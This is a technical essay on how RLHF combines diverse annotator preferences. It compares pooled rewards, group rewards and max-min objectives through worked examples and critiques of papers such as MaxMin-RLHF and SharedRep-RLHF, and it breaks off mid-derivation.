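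The new symbol $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Psi^{\top}\Psi$ built from the features, and it is positive when every difference in weights produces a difference in some reward. The other new symbol, $L_\pi$, is $1/c$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of any response. For a language model, $c$ can be no higher than the probability of the least likely text it could write, so $1/L_\pi$ is tiny and the formula gives no useful estimate of the gap's size. The formula should also square $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, because the proof squares the reward mismatch, and this correction makes the bound smaller than the printed one.

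A direct calculation is more informative. Substituting the exact solution for $\pi_u^*$ into $F_u$ gives

$$\mathrm{gap}_u(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*\big).$$

This holds for every policy, however a developer trained it. The gap is zero only when $\pi$ is the group's best policy, so when two groups have different best policies, any single policy leaves a gap for at least one of them.

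The table shows the gaps in the two-reply example with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives each reply half the time. The max-min row assumes that each group's two rewards average zero, which comparison data cannot confirm or rule out.

| Policy | How often it gives the secular reply | Gap for the larger group | Gap for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 60% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
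| Highest lowest reward (max-min) | 50% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Smallest largest gap | 44% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Max-min training reduces the smaller group's gap but doesn't remove it, and it leaves the larger group somewhat worse off. A group-conditioned policy could bring both gaps to zero by answering each group differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on trade-offs in RLHF, cites the theorem as showing that one scalar reward cannot capture diverse preferences. That is true, but fitting several rewards doesn't close the gap if they are all used to train one policy. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that learning several rewards still leaves the problem of producing a single model that accounts for them all.

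The last row of the table shows a mismatch between their theory and their method. The theorem concerns gaps, but the algorithm raises the lowest reward, and the two targets lead to different policies even in this small example. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) draws the same distinction for prediction. Standard worst-group training minimises the largest error of any group, while minimax regret first subtracts from each group's error the error that the best model for that group would make, then minimises the largest difference.

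### How the algorithm works

The first stage sorts annotators into groups using only their choices, and it therefore needs a record of who made each comparison. It also needs the number of groups, which the developer chooses in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some information is missing, in this case each annotator's group. It starts with one reward model per group and alternates between two steps:

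1. For each annotator, calculate how probable all their choices are under each reward model, by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual choices. Assign the annotator to the model that makes their choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it.

Suppose one reward model gives a secular reply a 70 percent chance of being chosen over a spiritual one, and the other model gives it a 20 percent chance. An annotator judges ten such pairs and picks the spiritual reply eight times. The probability of those choices is $0.3^8\times0.7^2$ under the first model and $0.8^8\times0.2^2$ under the second. The second probability is about 209 times as high, so the annotator joins the second group.

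This sorting would be useless if each person made only one comparison. All 60 people who chose the secular reply would go into one group and all 40 who chose the spiritual reply into the other. Both groups would look unanimous, and refitting would push their reward gaps towards infinity. Even with more comparisons, real annotators might not form recoverable clusters.

The second stage trains the policy on the max-min objective,

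$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

At each iteration, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then takes one step of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise that group's reward. The other groups' rewards do not affect that step.

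In the earlier example, the secular reply was worth 8 to the larger group and 2 to the smaller, and the mixed reply was worth 6 and 5. We can add a purely spiritual reply worth 2 to the larger group and 8 to the smaller. If the policy starts by mostly giving the secular reply, the smaller group has the lower reward, so the first steps all aim to raise it. Once that reward passes the larger group's, the algorithm switches to the larger group, and it then goes back and forth between the two. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the mixed reply six times in seven and the spiritual reply otherwise, which is worth about 5.4 to each group.

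If the process settles there, about 3/7 of the steps go to the larger group and 4/7 to the smaller, which has the same effect as maximising an average of the two rewards with those weights. Max-min training therefore still averages the rewards, but the weights depend on which group's reward is lower rather than on which group supplied more data.

### The first experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues began with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a dataset of film reviews. They drew 80 percent of the preference data from a group that always preferred the response with more positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier, and 20 percent from a group that always preferred the shorter response. After pooled training, the model wrote text that was very positive but too long for the second group. After max-min training, it wrote text that was both positive and short.

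A review can easily be both positive and brief, so one text can satisfy both groups. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when pleasing one group means disappointing the other. It also isn't obvious that pooling had to fail here. If length and sentiment were unrelated in the data, the shorter of two equally positive responses would win half of the comparisons from the larger group and all of those from the smaller one, or about 60 percent overall. A pooled reward should then favor brevity, though less strongly than it favors positive sentiment.

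The second set of experiments used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. In the first pair of groups, P1A wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and P1B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. P2A wanted concise answers and P2B very informative ones, while P3A wanted friendly answers and P3B unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

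The accuracy of the pooled reward model on P1 depended heavily on the mix of users in its training data:

| Ratio of larger to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the decline in accuracy happens by 2:1, where the model is already slightly worse than a coin flip for the smaller group. The overall figures weight the two groups equally. A developer who instead tested the 10:1 model on data with the same 10:1 mix would measure an accuracy of about 0.69, practically the same as with balanced data, and would see no sign of a problem.

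At 1:1 the pooled model does fairly well for both groups, with accuracies of 0.668 and 0.704. This would be impossible if the groups disagreed on every pair, because a reward model can match only one group on a pair that divides them. If both groups judged the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37 percent of them to produce these accuracies. Even annotators with opposite instructions presumably both prefer a correct answer to a muddled one.

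EM sorted every user correctly after the fourth iteration. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. These are the win rates in percent:

| Training | P1A | P1B | P2A | P2B | P3A | P3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
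| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The group rewards came from an even mix of users, so the fair comparison for max-min is with pooled training at 1:1. Max-min's lead for the smaller group on P1 is 60.0 to 45.1 against pooled training at 10:1, but it shrinks to 8 points at 1:1, where the other leads range from about 1 to 3 points. With one verdict per prompt, a win rate over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. All six differences favour max-min, which is some evidence for it, though they come from only three pairs of policies.

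Chakraborty and colleagues report no max-min run on the 10:1 data, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the max-min objective and how much from balanced data. A developer who knew the groups could get the benefit of balanced data by reweighting the pooled loss.

### Separate rewards without a max-min policy

The groups in these experiments were easy for EM to find because they were created by giving GPT-4 one of two opposite instructions. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested group rewards on simulated raters who were harder to sort. Their method, PA-RLHF (preference-aware RLHF), stops after fitting the rewards, so they did not train a policy or try to raise the lowest group.

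The PA-RLHF experiment used 60 simulated raters, who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred concise responses of 20 to 35 words, twenty preferred detailed responses of 60 to 90 words, and twenty preferred a technical, formal style of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time. PA-RLHF describes each rater by the average embedding (a numerical summary of a text's meaning) of the responses they chose and a measure of length. It then groups the raters into three clusters using k-means, which assigns each rater to the cluster with the nearest average, and fits a simple logistic reward model to each cluster.

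The clusters only partly matched the true groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Separate rewards nevertheless raised accuracy on held-out raters from 46.9 percent to 67.9 percent, and they helped all three groups:

| Group, as labelled in the results | Pooled reward | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 ("minority") | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 ("majority") | 56.2% | 63.5% |
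| Mode 2 ("minority") | 40.3% | 73.1% |

Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that averaging lets majority preferences dominate, because all three groups had 20 raters. The pooled baseline is also suspiciously weak, since 46.9 percent is worse than guessing. If raters prefer whichever response is closer to the length their group favors, the medium-length response should win two thirds of its comparisons against either alternative, so a working pooled model could have scored above 50 percent. The gap between the best and worst group fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but the test set had only about 240 comparisons from 15 raters, too few to establish a change of that size. The overall gain of 21 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

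Results on real annotators are much weaker. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used comparisons of Reddit summaries by 21 paid workers. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to learn a vector for each worker along with the rewards, then split the workers into two clusters by these vectors. Accuracy was 53.2 percent for one cluster's reward model and 52.7 percent for the other's, compared with 52.1 percent for the pooled model. Shashidhar and colleagues see this as confirmation that clustering helps. But all three models are barely better than chance, so a difference of about one point is weak evidence either way. People judging summaries may also disagree less systematically than GPT-4 does when told to be friendly or unfriendly.

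### Why the minimum tends to pick the worst-measured group

The groups that need protection have often supplied few comparisons, so their reward models will be inaccurate. In a fixed weighted average, a group with 5 percent of the weight contributes only 5 percent of its error. When training instead raises the lowest estimated reward, that estimate determines the whole training step, so its error has full effect.

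Suppose ten groups are equally well off. For nine of them, the estimated reward has a typical error of 0.1. The tenth supplied a hundredth as many comparisons, and since the error shrinks with the square root of that number, its typical error is 1. If all ten were equally well measured, each would have the lowest estimate a tenth of the time. With these errors, assuming they are normally distributed, the tenth group has the lowest estimate about 44 percent of the time, because any sizeable downward error puts it below all the others.

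Upward errors cause the opposite problem. If there are only two groups and the badly measured one is truly worse off by 0.5, its estimate will still be higher about 31 percent of the time. In those cases, training will start by helping the wrong group. The reward models stay fixed while the policy trains, so the same error affects every step.

The policy steps introduce another error. Each step raises the selected group's *estimated* reward, partly by finding responses that the group's reward model overrates. If that model is poor, the estimate can rise enough for the algorithm to move on to another group, even though the first group is no more satisfied.

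In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) weight all the groups instead of selecting only the lowest, giving more weight to groups with a lower running average of past rewards. Every group always keeps some weight, and one whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much. They tested this on survey questions, using countries or American demographic groups as the groups and models of up to three billion parameters. The lowest group's alignment improved by up to 28 percent over a plain average, and in most configurations overall alignment was higher than when training on only the lowest group's reward. A running average cancels errors that vary between batches of responses, but it doesn't correct a reward model that is wrong in the same way every time.

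### Borrowing data from other groups

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) address the shortage of data in *SharedRep-RLHF*. They reran the film-review experiment with varying group sizes and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority came close to parity with the majority only when its share reached roughly 20 percent. This agrees with a known bound on the error of a group's reward. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group alone. If a minority supplies 100 comparisons out of 10,000, its bound is about ten times as large as the majority's.

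SharedRep-RLHF assumes that groups weigh a common set of traits differently. In place of an independent weight vector for each group, it uses

$$\phi_u=B\,w_u,$$

where the $K$ columns of the matrix $B$ represent traits, such as brevity, and $w_u$ describes how much group $u$ cares about each. Every group's comparisons help to fit $B$, and only $w_u$ belongs to the group. The entries of $w_u$ cannot be negative and must add up to one, so with $K=2$ each group has just a single number of its own to learn. The max-min objective itself stays the same.

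Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for this method that depends on the total number of comparisons $N$ and not on $N_u$. This bound cannot hold for every group. If a group made no comparisons, the data would not determine its $w_u$, however large $N$ was. Sharing reduces the amount of data needed from each group, but each group must still supply some.

They also estimate how much extra data it takes to identify the lowest group. This estimate depends on a claim that the lowest group is always the one whose own best policy is the most spread out. The claim is false in general, because adding 10 to all of a group's rewards could lift it out of last place without changing its best policy. Groups with similar rewards are still harder to rank than groups whose rewards are far apart.

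Both groups in the film-review test valued brevity by design. The majority wanted only brevity, while the minority's score was 70 percent positive sentiment and 30 percent brevity. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority, where higher is better.

| Minority share | Minority, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority, SharedRep-RLHF | Majority, MaxMin-RLHF | Majority, SharedRep-RLHF |
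|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |

Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's improvement, but under MaxMin-RLHF the majority had the lower score in every row. When the minority made up 1 percent, SharedRep-RLHF therefore raised the lowest score from 0.445 to 0.687, a bigger gain than the minority's. One would expect a low majority score if MaxMin-RLHF kept optimizing for a minority whose reward it had estimated badly, although they did not test that explanation. Higher scores did not always bring higher win rates against the policy trained on true rewards. When the minority made up 5 percent, the majority's win rate fell from 34 to 15 percent under SharedRep-RLHF even though its average score rose.

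The second test used school mathematics problems. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 percent, but for the other 80 percent the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic explanations. The minority's average scores were:

| Minority share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
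| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF does better when the minority's share is at most 10 percent, and MaxMin-RLHF does better above that. This is statistically plausible, because shared traits help when a group has little data of its own but become a constraint once it has enough. The exact crossover is unreliable, because MaxMin-RLHF's scores fluctuate as the share rises, which suggests that individual training runs differ by much more than the reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004. The abstract's claim of a win-rate gain of up to 20 percent corresponds to the 5 percent row, where the minority's win rate rose from 4.9 to 25.3 percent.

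In the last test, on Anthropic's dialogue data, the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness. The majority had the lower average score, so a max-min objective should have raised its score. With a 1 percent minority, SharedRep-RLHF improved the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

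## When the objectives choose different responses

Badly estimated rewards explain some of the gaps between methods in those experiments. But pooled and group-wise objectives can choose different responses even with exact rewards and unlimited comparisons. The small examples below assume both to make the reasons easier to see, and they use rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale.

### When everyone has the same favourite

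Suppose every annotator ranks response A first, and developers draw comparison pairs uniformly at random. Without a KL penalty, A is then the best response under all three objectives: the pooled reward, the average of the group rewards, and the max-min objective.

Response A gives every group the highest reward that any response can give it, so no other response or mixture of responses can raise the average or the minimum. This is true regardless of the weights, how annotators are divided, or the zero point of each group's reward.

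Every annotator likes A more than any other response B, so each is at least as likely to choose A over a third response as to choose B over it. A also beats B more than half the time, so A has the higher average win rate. The fitted pooled reward follows the Borda count, which ranks responses by average win rate, so A has the higher reward too. The same argument applies within each group, so A also comes first in every group reward that developers fit to comparisons.

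Uniform sampling is more than the argument needs. It is enough that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, because A and B then face the same mix of opponents. If they don't, a unanimous favourite can lose. Suppose there are four responses with these rewards:

| Annotators | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 20 percent | 5 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |

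Developers collect comparisons only between A and C, C and D, and D and B. A beats C 62 percent of the time, C beats D 80 percent, and B beats D 89 percent. The fitted rewards match all three figures exactly, with A ahead of C by 0.48, C ahead of D by 1.36, and B ahead of D by 2.13. The rewards therefore put B ahead of A by 0.29, although every annotator prefers A. This happens because A is compared only with C, which most annotators like almost as much as A, while B is compared only with D, which most of them dislike. The comparisons between C and D don't fully correct for this, because they understate the difference between the two when a fifth of the annotators prefer D.

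If annotators choose without noise among $m$ responses, the pooled reward always selects a response that more than a share $1-1/m$ of them rank first. Call this response the favourite, and let $s$ be the share who rank it first. In the worst case, all the other annotators rank the favourite last and the same rival first, while the favourite's supporters rank that rival second. The favourite's win rates over its $m-1$ opponents then add up to $s(m-1)$. The rival's add up to $(1-s)+(m-2)$, because it beats the favourite at a rate of $1-s$ and always beats the other $m-2$ responses. The favourite has the larger total when $s>1-1/m$. This threshold is two thirds with three responses and 90 percent with ten. The secular reply in the earlier example could therefore lose with 60 percent of first places among three responses.

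The other objectives have no such threshold. A very small group with a strong enough preference can change which response the average objective chooses, and the max-min objective can choose a response other than the favourite if one group of any size likes the favourite least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling can rank responses differently from average utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. For example, suppose the secular, spiritual and scripture replies to the grieving user have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the 60 secular annotators, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 for the other 40. The average utilities are 0.76, 0.54 and 0.20, the same order as the majority's ranking. With noiseless comparisons, the pooled reward still selects the spiritual reply.

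Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) also has a guarantee for populations that nearly agree. Brodkey and colleagues measure disagreement as the average utility users would gain if each received their favourite instead of what the best single policy gives them. With utilities between 0 and 1 and $\kappa=4.6$ as before, their bound implies that NLHF loses at most 1.34 times this amount. If users would gain 0.05 from receiving their favourites, NLHF therefore loses at most about 0.07.

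In the opposite extreme, two equally large groups each value only their own favourite response. Every policy then has the same average reward and the pooled comparisons split evenly, so only the max-min objective selects a particular policy, which is the even mix described earlier.

### What the KL penalty changes

When everyone prefers the same response, the objectives agree that it is best, but with a KL penalty the policies they produce can still give it at different rates. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer A to B by 0.2 and the other 20 percent prefer it by 4. The reference model gives each response half the time, and $\beta=0.1$.

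| Objective | A's lead in reward | How often the policy gives A |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 0.56 | 99.6% |
| Share-weighted average | 0.96 | 99.99% |
| Max-min | 0.20 | 88% |

If both groups' rewards are zero at B, the mild group always has the lower reward, so max-min training uses only the 0.2 difference between that group's rewards for A and B. All three policies also depend on the reference model. If that model produced A once in a million responses, training on the pooled reward would multiply A's odds by 268, and A would still appear in only about one in 3,700 responses.

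With a more balanced reference model, the usual penalty still leaves the trained model strongly favoring the response that most annotators prefer. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*) put typical values of the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, an 80–20 split among annotators becomes odds of about a million to one in favor of the majority's response.

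Slocum and colleagues trace this to the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards variety in the policy's responses, and it keeps the policy close to text that the reference model finds likely. They give the two jobs separate strengths, $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness. With two responses, the pooled policy is then

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}.$$

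Here $p(y)$ is the share of comparisons that $y$ wins, and the ordinary penalty is the case $\alpha=\beta$. At $\alpha=1$, a policy that starts from a uniform reference model gives each response as often as annotators choose it. In the reported experiments, quality began to fall at high values of $\alpha$, and intermediate values gave the best results. This may be partly because some disagreement is error. If 20 percent of annotators clicked the wrong button, a policy that ignores their choices is better than one that reproduces them.

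### When a minority cares more

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A by 2 units, and 40 percent prefer B by 4. A's pooled win rate is

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)=0.6\times0.881+0.4\times0.018=0.536,$$

so pooling selects A with 53.6 percent. The share-weighted average reward selects B, because A's average lead is $0.6\times2-0.4\times4=-0.4$.

The results differ because the logistic function flattens out as the lead grows. The same curvature underlies the lower bound on distortion from Gölz and colleagues. Doubling the lead from 2 to 4 raises an annotator's chance of picking the preferred response by only 10 percentage points, so the minority's twice-as-strong preference has little effect on the comparisons. Even if the minority's lead were infinite, A would still win 52.8 percent of comparisons.

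If we keep the minority's lead at 4 and vary the majority's, pooling selects A when the majority's lead is above 1.53, while the average selects it only above 2.67. The two objectives disagree when the majority's lead is between these values.

The two objectives would agree if everyone's preferences were weaker. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, so the pooled win rate closely follows the average lead when leads are small. If the leads were 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 2 and 4, A would win only 49 percent of comparisons, and pooling would select B, as the group-wise objective does. If the leads grow with their ratio fixed at one to two, pooling switches to A once they pass about 1.3 and 2.6.

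For the max-min objective, set each group's reward at zero for the response it likes less. (Other zero points can give other answers.) If the policy gives A with probability $q$, the larger group gets $2q$ on average and the smaller group gets $4(1-q)$. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

$$2q=4(1-q),\qquad q=\tfrac23.$$

The policy gives A two thirds of the time, and each group gets an average reward of about 1.33. This result does not depend on the group sizes, so it would be the same if only 1 percent of annotators preferred B.

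The policy gives A two thirds of the time because A's supporters care less, not because they are the majority. They need their favourite more often to reach the same reward. If their lead rose from 2 to 4, the policy would give A only half the time. With these zero points, max-min therefore gives a group its favourite less often as its preference gets stronger, whereas the average gives more weight to a group that has more at stake.

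The KL penalty affects the three objectives very differently. These are the rates at which each policy gives A, again with a reference model that gives both responses equally often:

| Objective | No penalty | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 100% | 81% | 54% |
| Share-weighted average | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Max-min | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The max-min figure stays at two thirds because its objective has a sharp corner there. Until $\beta$ exceeds about 2.9, moving towards an even mix would lower the larger group's reward by more than it would reduce the penalty.

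### When there is a compromise

With two responses, the only compromise is to alternate between them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a third response that both groups find acceptable. Half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1.

If annotators choose without noise, the two halves of the population disagree on every pair, so each pair splits 50–50. The pooled rewards are then all equal, and training with any KL penalty leaves the reference model unchanged. Zhong and colleagues conclude that pooling can't identify B as the compromise. They propose fitting a separate reward for each group and choosing the response whose rewards have the highest minimum or the highest product across groups. Either rule selects B, which gives each group 0.5.

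That conclusion depends on two assumptions. Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same response to a prompt. A randomised policy that gives A and C half the time each also averages 0.5 for both groups, so the max-min objective ranks it equal to B. The share-weighted average is 0.5 for each of the three responses, so it ranks them equally.

The other assumption is that choices are noiseless. Let B be worth $c$ to both groups, and let annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. B's win rate against A is then

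$$p(B\succ A)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(c)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(c-1),$$

and by symmetry its win rate against C is the same. This exceeds one half exactly when $\sigma(c)>\sigma(1-c)$, or $c>0.5$. Pooling therefore finds the compromise whenever it costs each side less than half a unit relative to its favourite. At $c=0.8$, B wins 57 percent of its comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three responses equally often, the tuned model gives B 89 percent of the time, close to the 91 percent that it would reach with the true average reward.

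| What B is worth to each group | Pooled, noiseless choices | Pooled, Bradley-Terry choices | Average reward | Max-min over policies | Highest minimum for a single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Three-way tie | B | B | B | B |
| 0.5 | Three-way tie | Three-way tie | Three-way tie | B, or any policy that gives A and C equally often | B |
| 0.2 | Three-way tie | A and C tie | A and C tie | Even mix of A and C | B |

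In the last row, scoring each response by its minimum selects B, which both groups value at only 0.2, even though an even mix of A and C would give each group an average of 0.5. Someone might still prefer B because nobody ever receives a reply worth nothing to them. That reason concerns the value of each individual reply, which the average over many replies doesn't capture.

Noise can also lead pooling to select the compromise, B, when the groups are unequal. If 60 percent of annotators favour A and 40 percent favour C, pooling selects A when their choices are noiseless. With Bradley-Terry choices and $c=0.8$, annotators choose B over A 55 percent of the time and B over C 59 percent of the time, so pooling selects B.

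Annotators' choices are less noisy when their preferences are stronger. If the groups are again equal in size and every reward is multiplied by 20, each group values its favourite at 20, B at 16 and the remaining response at 0. B is still worth four fifths as much as each group's favourite, but annotators now almost always choose the response they prefer, and B wins just 50.9 percent of its comparisons. With $\beta=0.1$, the tuned model gives B only 42 percent of the time, although B's average reward is 6 units higher than that of either alternative. Pooling is therefore worse at finding a good compromise when the groups disagree more strongly.

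### When countries count equally

Group-wise objectives can differ from pooling even if they ignore strength of preference, because they may weight groups differently. Suppose one country supplies 80 percent of the annotators, and 60 percent of them prefer A. Two other countries supply 10 percent each, and 30 percent of their annotators prefer A. The pooled figure is

$$0.8\times0.6+0.1\times0.3+0.1\times0.3=0.54,$$

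so pooling selects A. If the three countries have equal weight, the average is $(0.6+0.3+0.3)/3=0.4$, which selects B. Averaging the countries' fitted rewards gives the same choice, since A's average lead is −0.43. A count of country majorities also selects B, by two to one.

This disagreement between a count of group majorities and a vote of the whole population is the referendum paradox of two-tier voting. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, list four American presidential elections in which it happened, the latest in 2000, when Al Gore won more votes than George W. Bush but fewer electors. They calculate that if districts are equal in size and every voter flips a fair coin, the paradox has a 16 percent chance of occurring with three districts, approaching about 20 percent as the number of districts grows. It can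 therefore occur even when no one country dominates the data.

In a weighted average of the country percentages, A scores higher than B when the large country's weight is above two thirds. Weighting countries by their share of annotators gives it 80 percent, so A is chosen, while equal weighting gives it 33 percent, so B is chosen.

A well-known intermediate rule weights each group by the square root of its population. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) credits the rule to Penrose, who showed that it makes every voter equally likely to be decisive if people vote independently. If we use the numbers of annotators as populations, the large country gets 59 percent of the weight. A weighted count of majorities then selects A, but a weighted average of percentages selects B, because average support for A is 47.6 percent. A developer who has chosen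 the weights must therefore still decide whether to count each country as a bloc or by its internal split. *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* (Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues, 2014) shows that the square root rule fails to minimise the probability of the paradox for some federations of three members.

The max-min policy gives A, which the large country prefers, more often than B, which the two small countries prefer. The large country's fitted reward favours A by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, and each small country's favours B by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. If each country's less-liked response has zero reward, the policy gives A with probability $q$, where $0.41q=0.85(1-q)$, so $q$ is about 68 percent. The large country again benefits from having the smaller reward gap. Its gap is small only because the country is divided, but a fitted group reward can't distinguish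 a divided country from one whose members all mildly prefer A.

(All these results also depend on the borders. Dividing the large country into regions would change the count of majorities and the equal-weight average without changing anybody's preferences.)

### When groups care about different prompts

A single policy answers many prompts, so groups can gain by accepting worse responses on prompts that matter less to them in exchange for better ones on prompts that matter more. Whether the max-min objective allows such trades depends on whether training takes the minimum across groups for each prompt or after averaging over prompts.

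Suppose two groups prefer opposite replies to two equally common prompts, one about religion and one about diet. The first group values its preferred reply at 3 units on the religion prompt and 1 on the diet prompt. The second group values its preferred reply at 1 unit on the religion prompt and 3 on the diet prompt. Each group values the reply it likes less at zero.

Suppose first that a developer applies the max-min objective to each prompt separately. On the religion prompt, let $q$ be the probability of giving the first group's favourite response. The first group then gets $3q$ on average and the second gets $1-q$. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at $q=\tfrac14$, where each group gets 0.75. The diet prompt is the same with the groups swapped, so each group also averages 0.75 over both prompts.

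A developer who instead averages each group's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum gets a different policy, which always gives the first group's favourite response on religion and the second group's favourite on diet. Each group gets a reward of 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other, an average of 1.5. No policy can raise both averages above 1.5, because the two groups' rewards add up to at most 3 on either prompt.

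The prompt-by-prompt method is worth 0.75 to each group, which is even worse than the 1 each would get if a coin flip chose the reply on each prompt. To equalise rewards within a prompt, the method gives the group that cares more its favourite reply only a quarter of the time, so each group mostly loses on the prompt that matters most to it.

For any policy, averaging the lowest group reward on each prompt gives a value no higher than the lowest of the groups' average rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues average over prompts before taking the minimum across groups in MaxMin-RLHF, and Zhong and colleagues also average over prompts first in their welfare rules. A developer can accidentally change this order by picking the lowest-reward group separately for each small batch of prompts. Training then moves towards the objective that takes the minimum on each prompt, and matches it when each batch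 contains one prompt.

Pooling can produce the same trade. If the groups are equally large and choose with Bradley-Terry noise, the first group's favourite wins 61 percent of the comparisons on religion, and the second group's favourite wins 61 percent on diet. Without a KL penalty, the pooled policy is identical to the whole-set max-min policy. If the choices were noiseless, the responses would tie and pooling would leave the reference model unchanged. A group-conditioned policy could give each group its favourite on both prompts, which is worth 2 to each group.

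There is still a case for the prompt-by-prompt minimum, because its guarantee of 0.75 holds on every prompt, while the whole-set guarantee holds only for the mix of prompts used in training. If 90 percent of users' questions are about religion, the policy trained on an even mix gives the first group an average of 2.7 and the second 0.3. Retraining on the new mix would bring both groups to 0.9. Even on the original mix, a member of the second group who asks only about religion always gets the reply they like less, with no diet questions to make up for it.

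### What drives each divergence

The results below ignore the KL penalty unless the table mentions it, and set each group's reward at zero for its least-liked response.

| Situation | Pooled reward | Average of group rewards | Max-min objective | What drives the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 2, 40% prefer B by 4 | A | B, weighted by share | A two thirds of the time | The logistic function compresses strong preferences, and max-min gives a group with a smaller lead its favourite more often |
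| Opposed halves, with a compromise B worth 0.8 to each | B with Bradley-Terry noise; with noiseless choices a tie, which any KL penalty resolves in favour of the reference model | B | B | Noiseless comparisons contain no information about what a compromise costs |
| One large country leans to A, two small ones to B | A | B, weighted equally by country | A 68% of the time | Weight per annotator or per country; max-min uses neither |
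| Each group cares by 3 about one prompt and by 1 about the other | With noise, each group wins the prompt it cares about more | Same as pooled | Worth 0.75 to each group prompt by prompt, 1.5 over the whole set | Whether training takes the minimum before or after averaging over prompts |

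## Comparing rewards across groups, and the rules that combine them

Max-min training has to find the group with the lowest reward, but comparisons cannot identify that group because they determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. The same data could therefore come from a group that is very dissatisfied or very satisfied. A trained reward model outputs some level for each group, but that level depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights, not on the annotators' choices.

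### Moving only the zero points

In the 60/40 case, the larger group prefers A by 2 units and the smaller group prefers B by 4. Let $c_1$ be the larger group's reward for B and $c_2$ the smaller group's reward for A, so each constant is a group's reward for the response it likes less. A policy that gives A with probability $q$ is worth $2q+c_1$ to the larger group and $4(1-q)+c_2$ to the smaller. Without a KL penalty, the lower of the two is highest where they are equal:

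$$q=\frac{4+c_2-c_1}{6}.$$

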